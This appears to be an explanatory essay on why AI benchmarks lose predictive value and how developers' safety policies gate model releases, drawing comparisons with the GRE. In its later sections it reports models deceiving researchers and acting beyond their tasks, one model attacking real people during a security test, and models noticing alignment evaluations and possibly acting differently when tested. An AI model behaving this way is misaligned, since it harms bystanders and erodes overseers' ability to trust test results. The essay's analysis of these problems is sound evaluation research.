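| Models from a narrower range | 4 | 0.57 | 32% |
| Leading models | 1.5 | 0.25 | 6% |

The index is equally accurate in every row. In this example, a model that leads another by 12 points will be more useful about 93% of the time. With a 3-point lead, that falls to 64%, not much better than a coin flip. Two models with the same score could easily differ as much as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did on Epoch's tasks.

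A study of leading models would also struggle to find the remaining correlation. Detecting a correlation of 0.25 with 80% probability takes about 123 models, far more than there are at the top. A researcher who found no correlation among the best six would learn almost nothing about the benchmark.

Collider bias can add to the problem when buyers don't choose by score alone. A lower-scoring model that stays on a company's shortlist has probably done well in a trial, so it will look better than lower-scoring models usually are.

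This supports the use of benchmarks in general, but it does little to help a company that has already narrowed its choice to three leading models. The weak correlation in the last row is the relevant one for that company. Dartmouth was in a similar position with high school grades. The company will usually learn more by trying each model on a sample of its own work than by comparing small differences in leaderboard scores.

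Range restriction should also be easier to overcome for AI models than for PhD students. A university can't see how rejected applicants would have done in its program, but a company can give the same work to models it doesn't plan to buy, including old and weak ones. With enough models and tasks, it could measure directly how well a benchmark predicts results across the whole range of scores.

Some companies probably have part of this evidence already. Fauss describes how a company that uses a model for customer service might test each new model before switching, and add harder cases when an earlier one mishandles something. Over time, the test should predict increasingly well how a model will serve that company's customers. But these tests are often proprietary and limited to one company's needs, so their results rarely help anyone else learn which public benchmarks to trust.

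## Why do AI benchmarks stop being informative?

A benchmark that distinguishes well between models when it comes out often stops doing so within a year or two. Sometimes the leading models get nearly everything right. In other cases the answers have ended up in the models' training data, the questions or grading are faulty, or developers have trained and selected models to score well on the benchmark. The GRE has had each of these problems, mostly in a milder form.

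### Scores that bunch together

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found 29 of them saturated. For each benchmark, it compared the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the gap that chance could produce. If the actual gap is small by comparison, the scores don't reliably show which of the five models is better.

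Akhtar and colleagues' index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index equals 1 when the two models tie and falls toward 0 as the gap widens, and a benchmark counts as saturated at 0.7 or above. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 87%. By the usual formula, the standard error of the gap is 2.0 points, R is 1.5 and the index is 0.11, well below the threshold. But Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. The formula then treats the 500 questions as about 22, which raises the standard error to 9.5 points and the index to 0.91, so the same benchmark counts as saturated.

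The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on this choice. When the researchers tried the usual formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, though their ranking by saturation hardly changed. The index also measures how close the models' scores are to each other rather than how high they are, so a benchmark on which five models tied at 30% would count as saturated despite having plenty of room for improvement.

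Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend with age could be due to chance. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. This is partly a result of the formula used to measure saturation, but more questions also make it easier to detect a small difference between models.

Saturation isn't a problem if models have really mastered the task. A company that needs only that task can then buy the cheapest model that does it.

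The GRE's quantitative section has a similar ceiling for physics applicants, whose scores cluster near the top. Their Physics GRE scores are much more spread out, so departments that wanted a finer comparison could already use that harder test.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that METR checked against maintainers' decisions, had several of these difficulties at once. Its 500 problems come from 12 Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the project's code as it was before someone fixed it. Its change has to pass two sets of tests that the model doesn't see, one that failed before the real fix and one that checks that nothing else has broken.

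The original SWE-bench dates from 2023, and some of its problems were ambiguous or impossible. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the benchmark, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that passed. Developers soon quoted scores on this smaller set whenever they launched a leading model. The best models solved about half of the 500 problems in early 2025, and the record later rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

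In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the problems themselves, engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

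In 49 of the 82, the tests were too strict. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In 26 others, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. In one, the description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests covered three.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems that OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark, and the 362 unaudited problems may contain more. Even 16% is higher than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

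If no model could solve those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the record was less than three points below that. Flaws like these matter most for high-scoring models. They could account for at most a third of the failures of a model that scores 50%, but more than four-fifths of the failures of one that scores 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the problems that OpenAI had classed as nearly impossible, which was a bad sign. One of them, from the web software Django, required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning used a fact from the project's later history, that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. A programmer working from the description alone wouldn't have had this information.

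OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three models reproduced the human-written fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given little more than its identification number. This is unsurprising because the problems and solutions come from public code that many AI developers use for training.

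The evidence shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points they gained from it. OpenAI competes with the makers of two of the three models, though it reported equally damaging results for its own. It concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect real improvement. That seems right for the small differences between the leading models, but it is too strong for large ones, since the largest rise in score in METR's study came with many more accepted changes.

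### Two replacements

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, less than ten months after making it.

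AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Even by the lower count, a model that passed every sound task and no broken one would score 73%. The best model scored 80%, so it must have passed some broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. On others, a model may have guessed what the tests required or memorized the fix.

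Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, took a different approach. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark meant to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's change. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed what a good solution must do.

Some of these criteria are blockers, which a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Some checks are automatic, such as checking that any tests the model writes fail on the original, faulty code, because a test that passes there can't detect the bug. An AI model judges less clear-cut matters such as readability.

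One FrontierCode task asks for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines straight to the error output. The program behaves correctly for now, so ordinary tests would pass it, but FrontierCode gives this solution a zero. If someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place, and the rest would still go to the error output.

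Cognition doesn't publish the tasks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, a model also gets a zero if it looks up the solution online during the test.

The first version of FrontierCode appeared in June 2026, and a harder one followed in October. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the new version has tasks from more projects, with larger changes and 43% more blockers. Cognition ran eight models on versions 1.1 and 2.0.

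| Model | Version 1.1 | Fall in points | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |

The best and worst of these models were 11 points apart on version 1.1 and are 28 points apart on version 2.0. Scores on version 1.1 had begun to cluster even though the best model got little more than half of the maximum.

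A wider spread of scores is useful only if it reflects differences that programmers would notice. FrontierCode's criteria are closer to a maintainer's judgment than SWE-bench's tests are, but its score still only predicts what a maintainer would decide. Maintainers are also inconsistent, since METR found that some rejected human-written changes that their projects had already accepted.

### Secret questions and equated scores

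ETS protects the GRE by keeping its questions secret and replacing them regularly. Test takers therefore answer different questions, and ETS uses a process called equating to make their scores comparable. In the simplest case, two equally able groups each take a different version of a test. If the first group averages 20 right answers and the second averages 18, the second version is harder, so 18 right answers on it should earn the same final score as 20 on the first.

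Keeping test questions secret sometimes fails. In 2002 ETS withdrew the computer-based GRE in China, Taiwan and South Korea and went back to paper there, because test takers had been posting questions from memory on websites. This was contamination in much the same sense as with SWE-bench Verified, but ETS could write new questions and keep the same test and scale.

Benchmark makers can also keep their questions private, but then outsiders can't check the questions for faults. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, though they had only four private benchmarks, too few to settle whether secrecy slows saturation. Secrecy also can't prevent saturation that comes from real improvement in the models.

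Equating is harder for AI benchmarks to copy, because it works only if both versions measure the same thing. In the FrontierCode table, SWE-2 is 2.4 points ahead of Grok 4.7 on version 1.1 but 4.7 points behind it on version 2.0, so no conversion between the two scales could fit both models. Cognition deliberately changed what the benchmark measures, which probably made it more useful, but people can now track progress from one version to the next only through models tested on both.

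Faulty questions are also easier to find on the GRE than in a coding benchmark. Nearly all GRE questions have a fixed answer, and with hundreds of thousands of test takers, ETS can see when strong candidates keep getting a question wrong. A coding problem can have many good solutions, and OpenAI needed at least six engineers per problem to decide whether the tests were fair.

### Picking the best of many scores

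A score can mislead even if every question is sound and secret. Suppose a developer has several variants of a model, all of which would score 70% on an endless supply of questions. On any real test, each variant is equally likely to score 68% or 72% by chance. A developer who tests one variant will report 70% on average. A developer who tests two and reports the better score will report 72% three times out of four, and 68% only when both are unlucky. That raises the average reported score to 71%, though neither variant is any better.

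The effect of luck on scores usually follows something closer to a bell curve, so the best score keeps rising as the developer tests more variants. With about 500 questions, the standard error of a score is around 2 points.

| Variants tested | Expected best score | Excess over true level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 71.1% | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 72.3% | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 73.1% | 3.1 points |
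| 27 | 74.0% | 4.0 points |

The last row uses a real number. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its organizers let some developers test many variants in private and publish only the score they preferred.

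To see how much luck affects scores, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was noise. This is correct, but a developer who publishes only the best score benefits from that noise. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high.

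The variants in a real search differ, so part of the gain from choosing among them is genuine. Singh and colleagues also tested two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, and the higher-scoring version may well be the better model. Their paper gives conflicting figures for the total gain in its simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 from 20, so its estimate isn't reliable. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

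Similar variants tend to be lucky or unlucky on the same questions, so picking the best one gains less. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that, under a range of assumptions, 27 related variants raise the lead needed for a convincing win about as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones would. They also found that in 391 of 394 pairs of neighboring models on another leaderboard, the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even assuming no private testing.

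Even without private testing, a leaderboard's top score can be too high, because first place usually reflects luck as well as ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect for a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 173 entries. The two leaders were tied at 79.2%, and about 0.9 points of that was probably luck. Seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

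Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, has tightened its rules. Its April 2026 policy requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they test before release is the one they will release, and Arena removes the score if the two differ. This should stop developers from advertising one model's score and releasing another. A score that a developer picked from many can still be high partly by luck, but votes cast after the release should gradually correct it.

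### Training for the test, and coaching

Developers can also train a model on material that resembles the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a fixed amount of training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. The leading developers had far more of this data than anyone else because their models appeared in more of Chatbot Arena's comparisons.

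People also prepare for exams, but they gain much less. In a 2009 review, the education researcher Derek Briggs estimated that commercial SAT courses raised scores by an average of around 30 points out of 1600. Test makers can also respond to coaching. In the early 1980s, ETS dropped two kinds of question from a former analytical section of the GRE after its researchers found that brief instruction raised scores on them.

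GRE test takers can pick their best score too, since ETS lets them choose which results to send. The quantitative section has a standard error of 2.6 points, so someone who took the test five times and sent the best result would gain about 3 points on average from luck alone. But taking it five times would cost $1,245 in fees and take months, while a developer can test another variant of a model in hours.

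### Why benchmarks wear out faster than the GRE

The GRE was a standard requirement for decades before most programs dropped it. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months as OpenAI's measure of progress in coding, and Cognition replaced the first FrontierCode in less than five months.

AI benchmarks stop being informative mainly because models keep improving. A fixed set of problems that challenges today's best models may be easy for those released a year later. Anyone can then see on a leaderboard that the scores have bunched together, without collecting data on how the models perform at work. Next year's PhD applicants, by contrast, will be about as good at algebra as this year's, so the GRE will separate them about as well as before. Its critics had to show that the scores didn't predict what departments cared about, which took years of following students.

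Developers can stop using a benchmark before anyone learns whether it was a good predictor. METR published its comparison of SWE-bench Verified scores with maintainers' decisions in 2026, the same year that OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. Developers then switched to another coding benchmark, whereas most PhD programs that dropped the GRE didn't adopt another test.

Doubts about what scores predict still have some influence on benchmarks. OpenAI complained, in part, that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer meant better programming, and Lu and colleagues cited METR's experiments to explain why they built FrontierCode.

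## Where do test scores decide whether an AI model is released, and could those tests lose their authority?

Test results can hold back an AI model, but a score alone rarely does. The leading developers describe in words the capabilities that worry them, run tests, and let senior staff decide what the results mean. No law seems to set a passing score.

A gate like this could lose its authority less visibly than the GRE did. A PhD program that dropped the GRE had to tell its applicants, but a developer can keep a gate while changing its tests or threshold.

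### What the developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns models that could sabotage organizations that rely on them, and one concerns automated research. None of the thresholds is a test score, and Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one.

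The research threshold is the closest to being defined by a number. It would be crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also be crossed if AI improved at double the usual rate, probably because AI was doing much of the research. If better methods and more computing power normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would bring an 81-fold gain, because two years of progress would fit into one. Applying this second test still requires someone to estimate how fast AI would have improved without its own help.

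Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and how to act on it. If the case for going ahead is mainly that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and a trust that helps oversee the company must also approve.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. An internal group makes recommendations, but management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse.

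Google DeepMind's policy is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning tests, then a broader assessment, then an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) added a new set of levels to track in some areas. Before a wide release, an internal body must approve a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is low enough (summarized in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*). An analysis called *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version as an improvement that still depends on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

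Other developers promise less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies, and only eight include conditions for halting development.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and also requires developers to publish a framework. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

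The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models should define levels of risk, decide in advance which levels they would accept, and release a model only if they judge its risk acceptable.

None of the three appears to set a score that a model must reach or stay below, and they leave developers to choose their own thresholds. This is unsurprising because company policies came first and served as a foundation for all three, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the California and European rules.

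A regulator can therefore more easily penalize a developer for breaking its own rules than for writing weak ones. This gives published promises some force, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less or use vaguer words.

### Quality gates and danger gates

A quality gate requires a high score. For example, a company might release a coding model only if it solves 80% of the problems on a benchmark. A danger gate restricts a model that scores high on a test of a dangerous ability, such as hacking, but it doesn't usually forbid release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could release a model that was far enough below the policy's thresholds, or one that had crossed a threshold if the required safeguards were in place.

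A quality gate based on a poor proxy can let through a model that disappoints its users. For example, METR found that maintainers would have rejected many coding changes that passed automated tests. A poor proxy can also block a good model. If no model could solve the flawed problems that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, a gate at 85% would have blocked every model. Either mistake costs the developer money, and disappointed users can often go back to the older model.

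When a release decision depends on a test of how dangerous a model is, the harms from the two kinds of error are less equal. If the test overstates the danger, the developer pays for safeguards it didn't need, and legitimate users lose access or put up with refusals. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI also argues that models with advanced hacking skills should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. But if the test understates the danger, much of the harm falls on people who never used the model, and it may be impossible to undo.

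The same flaw in a test can also have opposite effects at the two gates. Contamination raises scores, so it helps a weak model pass a quality gate but makes a harmless model look dangerous on a test of dangerous knowledge. Refusals lower scores, so on that kind of test, refusals like Claude Fable 5's on Humanity's Last Exam would make a model look safer than it is once someone finds a way around them.

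How accurate a danger test must be also depends on how much more harm one kind of mistake does than the other. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does 50 times as much harm as putting safeguards on a harmless one. The developer should then add safeguards whenever the model has more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that 95% of harmless models get a low score. The table shows the chance that a model with a low score is dangerous.

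| Chance of danger before testing | If the test misses 30% of dangerous models | If the test misses 5% of dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 24% | 5% |

When a model is unlikely to have dangerous capabilities to begin with, even the poor test is good enough to justify releasing it without safeguards. In the last row, neither test is good enough. The tests are the same in every row, so a danger test can stop being useful just because models have improved and a low score has become harder to believe.

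Alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, combine the worst features of both gates. The developer wants a good result, so training for the test or picking the best of many versions makes release more likely. But the harm from a wrong release is more like the harm when a danger gate fails.

### The model that OpenAI didn't release

An alignment gate changed a decision in September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to a summary of *The Wall Street Journal*'s report on the test results, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

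OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. It gave up a lot by shelving the model, which is good evidence that it takes the tests seriously. It's weaker evidence that OpenAI based the decision on a score, because "the bar" could be a number it had set in advance or a judgment it reached after reading the results.

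On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest danger level in OpenAI's policy. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI launched it the same month, with stronger safeguards. The Critical rating changed the conditions of release, while bad alignment results stopped a later model's release altogether.

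GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. If OpenAI fixed the problems, the gate worked as intended. But any noisy gate becomes easier to pass with repeated attempts. If each unsafe version of a model has a 10% chance of passing by luck and a developer tests five, the chance that at least one passes is 41%. Picking the best of many leaderboard scores creates the same problem. Nothing suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra passed by luck, but outsiders can judge this only if they know how many versions OpenAI tested and how much it changed the model between attempts.

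Anthropic's latest delay seems to have depended less on a test. In November, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted this. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Judgment can evidently be stricter than a test, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

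### When a model suspects it is being tested

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

People who take the GRE know that it's a test, but this does little harm because they can't answer algebra questions correctly through effort alone if they don't know the math. They can, however, change their behavior for a test. A driver who stays under the speed limit during a driving test may speed on the way home. Similarly, an alignment test is useful only if the model behaves much the same way when it doesn't detect a test.

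Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model never misbehaves. If the model acts the same whether or not it suspects a test, the developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time in situations like these. But if suspicion changes its behavior, and it suspects a test in 96% of runs, only the other 40 runs show how it acts when it doesn't. From those 40, the developer can be 95% confident only that an unsuspecting model misbehaves less than about 7% of the time, and that assumes the 40 runs resemble ordinary use.

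The 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently. It could have considered that it might be in a test and then acted as it would have anyway. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it's being tested.

Some evidence suggests that models act differently when they suspect they are being tested. In Anthropic's audits, an AI judge looked at readings of a model's internal states and rated whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic has said little about how the model's behavior changed, or even in which direction. I think this is the most important gap,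 because if the effect on behavior is small, the test results are still mostly valid.

A model may behave worse, rather than better, when it thinks a situation is simulated, so a test could exaggerate how badly it would act elsewhere. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. This belief may have made its behavior worse, but the model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behavior seriously even if the model seems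 to think the situation is simulated.

Newer models did better in these tests, but Anthropic and the Institute disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training could explain the improvement, and so could greater awareness of being tested. Either would raise the pass rate, so only the models' behavior in real use could show which explanation is right.

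### When tests can no longer rule a capability out

Tests for dangerous capabilities are already less reassuring than they were. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't established that the model could significantly help someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons. But because of the model's knowledge, Anthropic could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

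Anthropic (2026) later explained that its models passed most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, because producing a weapon takes much more than answering questions. Laboratory studies could provide better evidence, but they take so long that more capable models are available by the time they finish.

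In these cases, doubts about the test led to more restrictions, whereas doubts about the GRE led to fewer. Departments that stopped trusting the GRE no longer kept applicants out because of low scores. A developer that stops trusting a test of whether a model is dangerous will no longer accept a low score as sufficient reason to release the model without safeguards. That's a sensible default, but it depends on the developer continuing to treat uncertainty as a reason for caution.

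Automated research is a harder case. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't met its threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it stated in a document for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true. The first is about one model, while the second is about the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The policy allows Anthropic to count progress it expects but hasn't yet observed.

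An outside estimate gives the company's view some support. After about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The threshold in Anthropic's policy uses a different baseline, the rate of progress the company would expect without significant help from AI, and AI was already helping a year earlier.

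No benchmark score could have decided this question, because the answer depends on forecasts and on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The policy calls for stronger security and monitoring, and for outside review of any risk report with major redactions. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

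### How a gate could fade

A PhD program that dropped the GRE lost little and often drew more applicants, but the program itself suffered if it chose students badly. An AI developer that relaxes the test requirements for releasing a model can also benefit quickly, because it can sell the model sooner. But much of the harm from a mistake falls on other people, and the developer often writes, runs and interprets the test itself.

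Anthropic is the best-documented example because it keeps a public record of changes to its policy. These are some of the changes that affect how firmly a test or threshold binds the company.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | An overall argument that a model is far enough from a threshold replaced tests chosen in advance | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and the most accurate tests change often |
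| October 2024 | An early level of autonomous ability began to prompt more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards | Models at that level wouldn't need the stricter safeguards |
| March 2025 | Anthropic dropped a promise to define the next level's tests ahead of time | Capabilities don't fall neatly into levels |
| February 2026 | Anthropic stopped promising to keep its own risk acceptable whatever its rivals do | If careful developers pause alone, the least careful set the pace |
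| April and July 2026 | Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research | The threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" |

Most of these changes give the company more discretion, and the most important came in February. The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI notes. The policy now includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if other companies don't.

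The reasons are mostly good, though. Keeping a worn-out test just because the policy names it would put the rule ahead of safety. Anthropic has also added requirements, such as disclosing when it redacts a risk report. The July revision did make the research threshold harder to cross, because faster research now counts only if AI progress as a whole is speeding up. But Anthropic announced four months later that it had met the threshold, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had meant to avoid it.

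OpenAI is also rewriting its rules, the Preparedness Framework. It announced this in August 2026, after deciding that Astra might have reached the Critical level and another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). New evidence about what models can do is a good reason to revise a policy, but a developer also has the most to gain from a looser policy when such evidence appears. The timing alone therefore doesn't show whether the new rules will be stricter or looser.

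A developer can also grade itself on a fairly rigorous test. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the company's goal of finding ways around its own biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do the same. Anthropic built an automated system, compared its results with the outsiders' findings from April to September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. The outsiders' findings made this a better check than a purely internal target, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had passed.

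When a gate relies more on judgment, its result is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on claims such as the claim that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". It lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. Readers can disagree with an argument like this, but they have no pass mark to check it against. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such arguments an "aspirational north star" and says it's hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

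Competition could weaken release requirements as it weakened the GRE. According to AiNews, OpenAI has said that it may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so one developer's lax requirements could give another a reason to relax its own. OpenAI and Anthropic both complain about this pressure, but the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay show that developers don't always give in to it. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on shared thresholds and prove that their safeguards work before going past them, but according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it hasn't specified the first threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

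## What would keep a benchmark credible as a release gate?

A benchmark can stay credible as a release gate if people keep checking that its scores lead to good decisions. Educational testing has had rules for these checks for decades, and few benchmarks would meet them. But AI developers have an advantage over universities because they can try a model on real work before releasing it.

### What educational testing requires

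*Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014) is the main rulebook for American testers. AERA, APA and NCME, which represent education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists, have published it together since 1966. Under its rules, nobody should call a test "valid" without saying what it is valid for. Evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right courses doesn't show that it can distinguish good teachers from bad ones. Anyone who uses a score for a new purpose must justify that use, and may need stronger evidence when the stakes are high.

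One testing rule that fits release gates closely is that anyone who claims that a certain score predicts adequate performance should report how test takers with that score, and with other scores, later performed. A correlation isn't enough, because two coding benchmarks could both correlate at 0.9 with the quality of a model's work, and a score of 80% could still mean excellent work on one and poor work on the other. Testers should also describe any conditions that could affect the results, such as test takers' motivation or, for an AI model, whether it suspected it was being tested.

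Michael Kane, who studies testing, thought researchers had plenty of advice on how to collect evidence but much less on which evidence to collect. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), he proposed starting with what people want to conclude from a score and using that to decide which evidence they need. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain the four steps in his later work: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision.

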